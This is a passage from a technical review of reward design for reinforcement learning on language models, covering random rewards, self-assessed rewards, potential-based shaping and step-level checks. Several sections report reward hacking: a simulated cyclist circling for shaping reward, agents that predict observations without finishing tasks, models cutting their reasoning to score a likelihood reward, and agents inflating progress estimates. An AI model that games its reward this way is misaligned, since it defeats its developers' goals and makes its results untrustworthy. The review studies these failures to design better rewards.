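He and colleagues had more success with Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 64 from 4, 6 and 10 (6 × 10 + 4). They used the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The two small models they trained on 4,000 puzzles both did much better on new puzzles than models trained with average log-probability. The two models' true success rate kept rising even while their verdicts temporarily became less accurate.

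An untuned model learned from only one of two checking prompts, while a version already trained to follow instructions learned from both and went from just over 60% to over 80%. Countdown is unusually well suited to self-checking, because a small model can check an answer in a few mechanical steps. Checking a long proof can require as much insight as writing it, so success on Countdown is only weak evidence that self-checking would work on proofs.

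### Random rewards raise scores too

A higher test score after training doesn't show that the reward contained useful information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on deliberately bad rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | The correct answer | 29.1 |
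| Majority vote | The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | A wrong answer that the model tends to give | 24.1 |
| Random | Heads in a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Training on majority votes produced a 27-point gain, fewer than six points more than training on random rewards. The gain alone is therefore not good evidence that the votes taught the model much mathematics.

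By contrast, bad rewards did little for most Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. TTRL also often failed to help models outside the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test new rewards on several model families.

The model's existing habit of writing Python code partly explains the gain. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with any of the bad rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" produced 15 points of the gain without any training. The same opening lowered a Llama model's score by more than 20 points.

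Coin-flip rewards can strengthen a model's habits even though they reward and penalise every kind of answer equally often. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, but a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Clipping therefore doesn't restrict increases for tokens that are already likely, so training favours what the model already does. When the team turned clipping off, the steady gains disappeared, and individual runs rose or fell by chance.

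Some of the gains may also come from memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that many of the test problems were already in the Qwen models' training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that bad rewards push the model towards retrieving memorized answers. Shao and colleagues' results partly fit this. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and true labels added 15.3. On the 2025 exam, written after the models' training data ended, true labels did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found that the standard chat format sharply lowered the untrained Qwen models' scores, so some of the reported improvement may come from learning to handle the format.

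### A lottery with random rewards

Memorised problems can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards can also improve results on newly generated arithmetic problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two saved versions of OLMo-2, whose checkpoints are public. One came from the end of general pre-training, and the other from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding selected, task-focused data. Both were trained on the same responses with the same random rewards.

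When trained on responses written by the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. When trained on responses written by the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since both versions were trained on the same responses and rewards in each case, the difference has to come from the model that was learning. Mao and colleagues think random training can bring out abilities a model has but doesn't yet use reliably.

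Individual runs varied widely around these averages. In the group that gained 4.5 points on average, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80%, so the other fifteen must have gained less than half a point each on average. Random training sometimes produces a much better way of answering, but finding the lucky run requires a test with known answers, which is an outside signal even though the reward contains none.

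In another experiment, the team replaced the questions with random tokens. When the instruction to solve a maths problem remained, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The instruction alone seems to have brought out a way of working that training could strengthen.

Random rewards don't help in every setting. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the useful part of a noisy reward as 1 minus the rate at which it accepts wrong answers, minus the rate at which it rejects right ones. For a fair coin, this is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Two of the surveyed studies tested rewards with no useful signal left and found no learning. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain from random rewards, where there is one, comes from clipping, memory or the starting model. Whatever the cause, a practical safeguard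 is to compare any new reward with a random one, over several runs and in more than one model family.

### Gradient norms

Newer proposals try to find an intrinsic reward that lasts longer. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, reward the responses that would change the model least if it trained on them. They calculate the gradient g, which gives the direction and size of that change, and score a response of T tokens as

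S = −√T × ‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. The factor √T is there because gradients shrink as responses get longer. The system then ranks the eight responses to each problem and assigns rewards from −1 to +1.

The ranking does contain information about correctness. After ten training steps, a small Qwen model's top-ranked responses were right 70.5% of the time and its bottom-ranked ones 52.7%. Ten steps later, the figures were 72.3% and 63.4%, so the gap had halved. Wen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the model's overall improvement.

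Across three mathematics tests, training with the reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 42.6% to 69.8%. Training with self-certainty raised it to 66.5%, and training with true labels to 67.1%. But the untrained 7B model had scored 43% on a test of grade-school maths, while the smaller 3B model scored 68%. This suggests that the 7B model had trouble presenting its answers, which almost any training might fix.

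The experiments are also too short to show that gradient norms avoid collapse. They ran for 66 to 198 steps, while majority voting under the best settings lasted about 1,000 steps before collapsing. Over 198 steps, self-certainty visibly declined and the gradient reward didn't, which is encouraging but inconclusive. The experiments also used only Qwen2.5 models and didn't include a random reward for comparison.

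There is also reason to expect this training to sharpen the model, because the gradient norm is partly another measure of confidence. If a model gives a token probability p, training on that token pushes up the token's score in the final layer with a strength of 1 − p. The push vanishes as p approaches 1, so responses made of tokens the model is sure about tend to have small gradients. The method can also fail in familiar ways. Without the √T factor, the 3B model wrote longer and longer responses, and its score on the grade-school test fell to 0.08%.

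### The probability of a reference answer

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, use probabilities differently. The model writes out its reasoning z for a prompt, and the reward is

R = log π(a* | prompt, z),

the logarithm of the probability the model then gives to a known reference answer a*. The number comes from the model, but a* comes from outside. The reward can't turn a wrong majority into the target, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply to it.

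On problems with short answers, this reward worked about as well as checking each answer. When a small Llama model trained with it always chose its most likely next token, it scored 43.3% on a set of contest problems, against 42.7% with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. With tokens sampled according to their probabilities instead, it scored 34.7%, against 41.4% with right-or-wrong rewards.

The logarithm is important for long answers because it still distinguishes between tiny probabilities. A model has almost no chance of reproducing a page-long proof word for word, so the plain probability is practically zero regardless of the reasoning, and models trained on it learned nothing.

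With the logarithm, the models learned from proofs but stopped reasoning. On a collection of about 50,000 proofs, a small Qwen model's average reasoning shrank from 226 tokens to about five, no more than the formatting takes up. It predicted the proofs no better than a model trained to copy them. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that before training, shorter reasoning was already associated with a higher probability for the reference answer, so training would reward cutting it. Penalties for short reasoning kept it from disappearing but lowered performance. The team notes that a related method eventually beat copying, after roughly ten times as much training.

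Even if longer training solves that problem, the method needs a reference answer for every training example, which rules out open conjectures.

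## How can an outside check be spread over the steps of a long task?

An outside check stays the same while a model trains, but on a long task it usually gives only one number, at the end of perhaps a hundred steps. Designers can add bonuses along the way, but a badly chosen bonus makes things worse because the system may learn to collect it without ever finishing the task.

### The bicycle that went in circles

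Randløv and Alstrøm gave the classic example in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short row of positions with a goal at the end. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step forward, a step forward earns a net 2 points and a step back loses 1. Each round trip then earns 1 point, so an agent that keeps going back and forth eventually collects more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

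The fix is to give each position a number, called its potential, and add the change in potential to the agent's reward at each step. If the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns −1 + 3 = 2 points, but a step back now loses 1 + 3 = 4. A round trip loses 2 points, the same as before the bonuses were added.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general rule. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, and let γ be the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards once for every step of delay. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

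F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding this bonus never changes which policy, or way of choosing actions, is best. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over a rollout that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If all end states have potential 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses the condition on end states, because without it an agent could gain by stopping in a state with high potential. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy look best in some task unless the designer has further information about the task.

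Discounting makes the cancellation slightly harder to see. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0 at A and 3 at B, moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. Moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3, which is discounted to −2.7 because it comes one step later, so the loop earns nothing. Some other loops leave a small remainder, which *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) puts at up to 0.06 for a six-step loop in its own setting, where γ is 0.99. Even then the agent gains nothing overall, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If the potential starts at −1, the total bonus is 1 for any finished rollout. An agent that loops first earns 0.06 from the loop, but the delay reduces the rest of its bonus from 1 to 0.94.

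The theorem is about the best policy and doesn't guarantee that an agent will find it. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and one of the potentials is based on the straight-line distance to the goal. Halfway there, a step towards the goal earns a bonus of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava earns 0.5 because death ends the attempt and the potential jumps from −0.5 to 0. The bonuses over a whole attempt add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the reward at the goal separates the two outcomes, and an agent that has never reached the goal can't learn from that reward.

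Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy. The best moves would then score zero and worse moves would score below zero, so the agent would only have to look one step ahead. But nobody knows those values for a hard task. Recent methods for language models use substitutes, and few of them follow the formula.

### Checking moves with a solver

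A process reward model learns to score the individual steps of a solution. The first ones learned from labels that people supplied. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, credit Hunter Lightman and colleagues' *Let's Verify Step by Step* with showing that human step labels help in mathematics. Such labels require someone who can judge every step, so later systems such as Math-Shepherd generated labels automatically from sampled solutions. With either kind of label, the scores come from a trained model, which can be wrong.

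For some tasks, an ordinary program can score the steps exactly. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for three puzzles in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the program finds every shortest solution from the current position. In Sudoku, it has the unique solution and prefers cells whose values are forced by the digits already on the grid. In Minesweeper, it lists every arrangement of mines that fits the visible numbers and picks the safest cell. A move the program would choose scores +1, any other acceptable move scores 0, and an illegal move or a wrong Sudoku digit scores −1.

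These scores aren't differences in potential. If training added them up over a rollout, a Sokoban player could often collect points like the cyclist, by repeatedly stepping away from the solution for 0 points and back for 1. Yuan and colleagues instead sample four responses at each position, compare their moves only with one another, and continue the rollout from one of the best. Each move gets credit only for its own score, so stepping away always scores lower than a move on a shortest path.

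The table shows how many puzzles Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved after each kind of training. VinePPO scores each step by sampling new continuations from it, and here it sampled three per position.

| Training | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Final result only (GRPO) | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| Sampled continuations (VinePPO) | 6.8% | 0% | 3.0% |
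| Checked moves | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |

The methods used unequal amounts of computation, and each figure comes from a single trained model, but the differences between the figures are large. The checks take little time, from under 0.1 milliseconds per move in Sudoku to about 98 milliseconds in Sokoban.

Checking moves this way requires a program that already solves the puzzle, and anyone who has one has little need for a language model that solves it less well. The training is more useful if it carries over to other tasks. When Yuan and colleagues added the puzzles to ordinary mathematics training, the average score on seven reasoning tests rose from 49.3% to 52.8%. With only final rewards for the puzzles, it rose to 51.3%, so the move checks added about 1.5 percentage points.

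They also replaced the solver with a stronger model on simulated customer-service tasks. This model received hidden information, including the reference solution, and proposed three actions at each point. The smaller model scored +1 for matching any of them. On held-out airline tasks, it succeeded 46.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% when trained with final rewards alone. In telecom, which was absent from training, it reached only 22.5%, compared with 20.2% without training. A good action that the stronger model hadn't proposed scored 0, so this check, unlike the puzzle solvers, can fail to credit good actions.

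### Tracing the final check back to actions

Many final checks consist of smaller ones. A program that grades a flight booking might test whether the booking exists, whether the price fits the budget and whether the route is right, but report only a single pass or fail. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovers these smaller checks and traces each one to the actions that affected its result.

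An engineer first writes an adapter that exposes the separate tests and the rule for combining them, and confirms that the rule reproduces the original verdicts. After a rollout, the system searches the log for actions that changed, revealed or finalised each tested fact. It then looks for a small set of tests whose failure would have lowered the score of a successful rollout, or whose repair would have raised the score of a failed one. This only requires recalculating the verdict, so it takes no new rollouts. Finally, the system adds limited credit or blame to the actions linked to those tests, on top of the usual GRPO advantage. If the system finds no link in the log, it leaves the advantage unchanged.

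If an agent finds the right shoes but buys them in the wrong size, GRPO penalizes the search as much as the purchase. VICT can add a penalty to only the actions connected with the size.

Li and colleagues tested VICT on ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate rose from 77.6% under GRPO to 93.7% under VICT on the chores, and from 66.1% to 83.6% in the shop. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained more, 18 points on the chores and 25 in the shop. The best competing method for dividing credit among steps came much closer to VICT on the chores than GRPO did, reaching 91.4% with the 7B model.

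A control experiment supports the explanation. When the team linked the tests to random actions and kept everything else the same, success fell to 79.4% and 67.3%, barely above GRPO. Rewarding each test without tracing it to an action gave 88.6% and 78.2%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having separate tests, as long as credit isn't assigned to random actions, and accurate tracing adds another five points.

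Each adapter took 118 to 238 lines of code and 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work, and training took 12–17% longer. A link does not prove that an action caused the success, because a redundant action can also touch a tested fact. The method has no obvious use when the final grader is a language model that gives an overall impression, because there are no separate tests to expose.

### Restarting before and after a segment

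If a system can return to an earlier point in an attempt, it can measure progress by trying again from there. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ProVer. A judge model compares a successful attempt with failed ones and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may explain the different outcomes. The system then restores the task to its state just before the segment and runs the current model from there to the end eight times. It does the same from just after the segment. The difference between the two success rates estimates how much the segment raised the chance of success.

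Suppose two of eight continuations started just before the segment succeed, and six of eight started just after it succeed. The estimate for the segment is 6/8 − 2/8 = 0.5. If two of the eight original rollouts succeeded, GRPO as Jung and colleagues use it gives a successful rollout an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The segment's tokens then get 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, and the rollout's other tokens keep 0.75.

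Sixteen continuations give only a rough estimate of the improvement. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 8), or about 0.15, for each success rate and about 0.22 for the difference, so a rough 95% range for the true improvement is 0.1 to 0.9. If the segment made no difference and eight of the sixteen continuations were going to succeed anyway, at least six of those eight would still be continuations started after the segment about 7% of the time, by chance. Halving the standard error would require four times as many continuations.

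ProVer also ignores negative estimates, so its errors don't average out. If a useless segment has a 50% chance of success before and after it, the second set of eight still beats the first about 40% of the time, and the average bonus in those cases is about 0.24. Jung and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under their assumptions, but discarding the negative estimates makes the bonus biased.

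The judge makes up for some of this by choosing promising segments. On SearchQA, a set of questions that require searching a collection of texts, 62.5% of the segments the judge proposed got a positive estimate, compared with 19.5% of random segments. The judge didn't have to be a very strong model, since GPT-5.4 mini led to better results than the full GPT-5.4 on all three tasks.

Across ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, ProVer raised average success from GRPO's 54.1% to 59.4% with Qwen3.5-2B, and from 60.1% to 64.4% with the 4B model. Giving GRPO the same number of extra rollouts didn't help, so the gain seems to come from where ProVer uses them. With the 4B model, generated text increased by 2–17%, and the judge cost 4 to 11 cents per training step.

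A restart measures value for the current model, so an insight that only an expert could build on gets an estimate of 0.

### Dividing the final reward

A separate model can also learn to estimate what each step contributed, without any restarts. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, first collect many rollouts with their final rewards. They then train an estimator that gives every step a number cₜ, and penalise it by the squared error

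(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N − R)²,

where R is the final reward. The contributions in a successful rollout should therefore add up to about 1, and those in a failed one to about 0.

The final reward doesn't determine each step's share of it. In a successful five-step rollout, the estimator's error is zero whether it assigns 0.2 to every step or 1 to the last step and 0 to the others. It can separate useful steps from useless ones only if similar steps appear in many rollouts that end differently.

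Circling shouldn't add to the total, so the sum gives some protection against the cyclist's trick, but only while the rollouts resemble those the estimator learned from. Wang and colleagues also give a bonus for every action that the simulation can carry out. This bonus has no such protection, so an agent could in principle collect it by walking back and forth between two rooms.

On ALFWorld tasks that were new to the agent, Llama-3.2-3B succeeded 79.1% of the time, compared with 73.9% with ordinary training on the final reward and 75.4% with the best competing method. With either the bonus for executable actions or the progress estimates alone, it succeeded 77.6% of the time. The test has 134 tasks, so adding the estimates to the simpler bonus solved two more tasks. The method needs a large set of rollouts in advance and a second language model as the estimator, which is a lot to require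 for two more tasks, though the paper reports an average gain of 2.5 points over the previous best method across three environments.

### Building the check into the task

A designer who creates a task can create its step checks at the same time. Ng and colleagues derived potentials from subgoals, for example for an agent that must collect numbered flags in order. In Tev, Hu and colleagues create step checks on a much larger scale. A program generates a complete and correct data set, writes it to files, and then damages the files, for instance by deleting or duplicating entries, while keeping a record of the damage. The program can therefore compute what the files should look like after each stage of the agent's repair.

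The potential Φ is a weighted sum over these stages and runs from 0 to 1. A stage can't score higher than any stage it depends on, so a polished summary of a broken table earns no more than the table. The reward for a whole rollout is

R = (1 if the work passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final state).

The bonus at each turn is the change in the potential Φ, so breaking something and fixing it again earns no net bonus. Unlike Ng and colleagues, Tev's designers let the agent keep the potential it has at the end. This gives different rewards to eight failed rollouts that made different amounts of progress, which GRPO needs, but it also changes the agent's objective.

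A pass earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25, so every pass scores higher than every failure. But a plan that never passes can still have a higher average score than one that sometimes does. A risky plan that passes 10% of the time and otherwise loses all progress averages 0.125, while a cautious plan that always gets 90% of the way but never passes averages 0.225. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen.

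They trained Qwen3.5-9B with several versions of the reward and tested it on 18 difficult computing and mathematics tasks. When trained only on the final check, it averaged 0.25 out of 1, no better than the untrained model. With the progress reward, it averaged 0.29, and each training step took 9 GPU-hours instead of 17. Another version rewarded the agent at every turn for the level of Φ instead of for increases in it. Its average score was the same, but its rollouts were longer and more of them ran out of context before submitting. This resembles the cyclist's mistake, since the agent gets more reward by staying in a good position than by finishing.

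With five attempts per task, Qwen3.8-27B solved five tasks at least once after training, up from three before. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also solved five, but they succeeded in 28% of single attempts, compared with 16% for the trained model. Training took about four days on four multi-GPU machines. Each new kind of workflow also needs its own generator and graders, which coding agents helped to write.

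### Where step checks are available

What each method needs determines where it can work, and especially whether it can help when every rollout fails.

| Method | What it needs | Does it help when every final reward is 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Checked moves | A program that solves the task from any position | Yes |
| VICT | A final check made of separate tests, and a detailed log | No |
| ProVer | A way to restore earlier states, and some successes | No |
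| SPA-RL | Many earlier rollouts, including successes | Yes, once the estimator is trained |
| Tev | A known solution, with known intermediate states | Yes |

VICT takes the direction of its correction from GRPO's advantage, so it adds nothing when all the advantages are zero. ProVer examines only groups in which some rollouts, but fewer than half, succeed. Both can therefore speed up learning on tasks a model sometimes solves, but neither can help it start learning a task it never solves.

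An open conjecture meets almost none of the requirements in the table. Restoring an earlier draft of a proof is easy, but if no attempt to finish it succeeds, the estimated success rate is 0/8 both before and after the segment. Lean can check each step, but only for validity. Developers can still train a system with step checks on related problems that have known solutions, and hope that the skill transfers.

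### When the step check is wrong

Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels in Sokoban by randomly swapping scores of +1 and 0. Success fell from 28.4% to 14.6% with 20% of the scores swapped, and to 16.8% with 40% swapped. The difference between 14.6% and 16.8% is small enough to be chance. Both results were still slightly above the 12.2% achieved with final rewards alone.

According to the formula in Gupta and Joshi's survey, swapping 20% of the labels should leave 60% of the useful signal, and swapping 40% should leave 20%. Good moves still score higher on average in both cases, so the amount of damage from swapping only 20% is surprising. One likely reason is that the labels also determine which move the rollout continues from. A wrong label can make it continue from a move that pushes a box into a corner, and no later move can get the box out.

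Errors in step scores seem to matter less when the scores only adjust a reward for the final result. VICT's random links credited the wrong actions throughout training, yet the model did about as well as it did under plain GRPO. The puzzle training, by contrast, had no final reward. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but it makes sense to keep the final reward and limit how much step scores can change it.

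A check can also judge a step correctly and still be a poor guide to progress. Xu and colleagues score what their rules can verify, such as whether a quotation appears in its source, whether code passes the agent's own tests again, and whether a numerical equation is true. Adding these scores to the final reward raised Qwen3.5-4B's average on five tests from 45.0% to 48.0%, compared with 46.4% when the scores came from an LLM judge. The rule-based scores were weaker than the judge's on visual problems, where the rules can confirm that the model looked at part of an image but not that it understood it.

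On HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining several articles, the team also tried training with step scores alone. These scores were based on the correct supporting passages, so the check was about as good as such a check can be. The model answered 47.3% of the questions correctly, hardly more than the 46.8% it answered without training. The final reward alone gave 57.7%, and the two together gave 61.4%. Finding the right passages is real progress towards an answer, but rewarding only that step doesn't train the model to use them.

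## Can a system measure its own progress step by step?

Checking each step externally requires a solver, a known solution or earlier successes, and many long tasks have none of these. A model's own probabilities and assessments are available at every step, so researchers have tried using them to score steps. The methods with the best results still use outside information during training, usually the right answer or the final outcome.

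### Rewarding a change of belief

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small models to play Twenty Questions. The small model asks yes-or-no questions, a larger model answers them, and the small model wins if it names the secret word within 20 turns.

After each answer, the training program gives the model the conversation so far, followed by the words "Is the secret", and records the probability the model assigns to the true word coming next. Auzina and colleagues call this probability the model's belief. If an answer moves the belief from b to b′, the step's score is log(b′/b). With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits, and each doubling of the belief adds one bit.

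Suppose the belief starts at 0.05 and three questions move it to 0.10, 0.08 and 0.40:

| Question | Belief before | Belief after | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.32 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.40 | +2.32 |

The scores sum to 3 because the belief ended eight times as high as it started, and 8 is 2³. The values in between cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, so the total depends only on the belief's first and last values.

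The logarithm also makes the reward favour informative questions. If 1,000 words are equally likely, a question that splits them in half doubles the probability of the true word whatever the answer, so it always earns one bit. A guess such as "Is it a giraffe?" earns about 10 bits if it is right, but that happens in one game in a thousand. Otherwise it earns about 0.0014 bits, so its average is about 0.011 bits. This calculation assumes that the model updates its probabilities correctly, which a real model does only roughly.

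In training, Auzina and colleagues replaced negative scores with zero, which would raise the example's total from 3 bits to 3.32. Losses then no longer cancel gains. A system whose belief kept moving between 0.10 and 0.08 would earn 0.32 bits each time the belief returned to 0.10, much like the cyclist who earned reward by riding in circles.

That trick is harder to use here. A truthful answer only rules out wrong words, so it should never lower the probability of the right one, and a drop usually means the model misread the answer. Training also compares each turn with the same turn in other rollouts, so a question that lowers the belief tends to score below the group's average. When the team kept the negative scores, training went noticeably worse because large penalties could outweigh the reward for winning. A weight of 0.1 on the belief reward worked best, and training collapsed at 0.5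 or more.

### From twenty questions to fifty

The team first taught two Qwen3 models the game from examples. It then trained them by reinforcement learning on 1,000 words, either with a reward based only on the whole game or with the belief reward added. The table gives their success rates on 433 new words.

| Model | Examples only | Whole-game reward | With belief reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
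| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, with about 670 billion parameters, won 14.4% of the games. It had no special training for the game, so the comparison mainly shows that asking good questions is a skill that ordinary training doesn't teach well.

The larger trained model also still outperformed its starting version when each had up to 128 attempts per word. Sharpening alone would mostly improve the first attempt, so the training seems to have let the model find some words it would otherwise rarely have found.

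It is less clear how the reward helped. After training, the 4B model's belief in the right word rose faster than before. The 1.7B model's belief rose no faster, yet its success rate more than doubled. Both models learned to repeat fewer questions, which may explain part of the gain.

The behaviour carried over to games longer than any in training. With 50 questions allowed, the 4B model's lead over the version trained on the whole-game reward grew from about 9 percentage points to 26. It also led by 12.6 points at guessing cities, 28.5 at solving murder mysteries with five suspects, and 11.1 at diagnosing customers' problems. However, a 50-question game is still short compared with a day of research, and all of these tasks depend on the same skill, asking for missing information.

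The reward can't be computed when the true answer is unknown. In another experiment, the model wrote eight questions at each turn, a program obtained the answer to each, and the system kept the question that most raised the model's belief in the secret word. Success improved at every model size, but only because the program already knew the word.

The belief reward is therefore only partly intrinsic, like Kwiatkowski and colleagues' reward for the probability of a reference answer. Replacing the true answer with the model's favourite would remove the outside information and reward the model for growing more confident, whether or not its favourite was right. Auzina and colleagues also warn that a single reference answer may be too narrow for tasks with several good solutions. For example, a step towards an unfamiliar proof of a theorem could lower the probability of the textbook proof.

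### Step scores without the answer

An agent can get a signal at every step without knowing the goal if training rewards it for predicting what it will observe next. The idea is that good predictions require good memory and an understanding of the surroundings. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* tested this reward on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, with Qwen3 models of three sizes.

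*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that every run ended with nearly perfect predictions, almost no completed tasks, and episodes that ran to the maximum length. Making the reward potential-based didn't prevent this. The title refers to an old objection to theories of the mind as a prediction machine: a creature that only wanted to avoid surprises could sit in a dark room. An agent can often predict its next observation by doing nothing useful, whereas a change in belief about the secret word at least concerns the goal.

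*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* derives step scores from reinforcement learning that has already been done. It divides the probability the trained model gives an action by the probability given by the reference model used in training. The logarithm of this ratio is the score, called the progress advantage. If training raised an action's probability from 10% to 30%, the score is about +1.6 bits. If it lowered another action's probability from 20% to 5%, the score is −2 bits.

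This might work because, as in the formula for majority-vote training, a response's reward determines how much an update changes its probability. Comparing the old and new probabilities therefore recovers the reward, up to a constant. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* derives a version of this result for agents whose actions have uncertain results. Anyone who has the models from before and after training can compute the score on a new task without knowing the answer. But the score reflects only what the earlier training rewarded, including any mistakes in those rewards, and an unfamiliar research problem may not resemble anything in that training.

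### Reviewing an attempt in hindsight

An agent can also describe its progress in words. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, first checked whether asking for such an estimate helps. Before each action in WebShop, the simulated online shop, the agent estimated its progress, and the system added the estimate to the prompt for its next action.

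The success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5% with a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% with GPT-5.1. In one case, the agent estimated its progress at 80% because it counted a colour as selected when the colour was only available.

The estimates became more useful when the agent first saw examples from completed attempts. The same model had reviewed these attempts, knowing how they ended, and written a progress estimate for every step. With these examples, success rose to 59.6% and 47.3%. The same attempts with random percentages and made-up reasons also raised success above the original scores, to 57.8% and 45.3%. Seeing past attempts therefore accounts for some of the gain, and sensible estimates add about two points.

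Ma and colleagues turned this into a training method called RePro. The agent writes an estimate of its progress before each action. After the attempt ends, it sees the outcome and estimates its progress at every step again. The training reward for each step is proportional to the rise in the revised estimates over that step.

Suppose an agent shopping for shoes estimates its progress as 0%, 50% and 80% along the way, then buys the wrong size. Afterward, it reviews the attempt and revises the estimates to 0%, 40% and 20%, because it sees that its last choice before the purchase was a mistake. The step from 0% to 40% earns a bonus, and the step from 40% to 20% gets a penalty. The agent is also rewarded when its original estimates agree with the revised ones, so it should learn to notice such mistakes earlier. The environment's reward for completing the task stays in place.

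Before this training, the models learned the format from a small set of successful attempts that DeepSeek-V4 had reviewed. The table gives average success rates on WebShop late in training. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken in identical situations.

| Model | GiGPO | With unrewarded running estimates | RePro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.8% | 67.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.6% | 68.2% | 79.7% |
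| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8% | 74.7% | 80.5% |

Just asking for estimates had hurt the untrained agents, but it helped once the model could learn from its results. Rewarding high running estimates, which an agent can raise by writing bigger percentages, was much less reliable. It lowered the 7B model's score on WebShop by four points and the 1.5B model's score on ALFWorld by almost 13 points.

RePro's bonus also depends on the agent's own review of its attempt, but the agent writes that review after the outcome. The training update applies to what the agent wrote while acting, not to the review, so it doesn't directly reward generous reviews. Still, the reward formula has no penalty for rating a failed attempt highly, and a longer run might show whether the reviews stay accurate.

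The hindsight reward is probably responsible for much of the improvement. When the models received the same preparation but then ordinary GiGPO training, their best WebShop scores were five to seven points below RePro's. But on ALFWorld, the 7B model scored 97.8% with only a penalty for badly formatted estimates added, against 97.5% with RePro, so the full method may add little on easy tasks.

Ma and colleagues also measured how far the estimates separate successful attempts from failed ones. For the 3B model, the average gap at each step was 1 percentage point before RePro and 32 after. This comparison is unfair to the original agent because its estimates came while it was working, whereas RePro's came from the review, when the agent already knew whether it had succeeded. The gap shows that the reviews reflect the outcome, but it doesn't show that an agent halfway through a task can tell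 whether it will succeed.

The evidence therefore supports using RePro to divide up credit during training, on tasks with an outcome that someone can check. Its running estimate is still largely untested as a measure of progress on unfinished work.

### Noticing repeated actions

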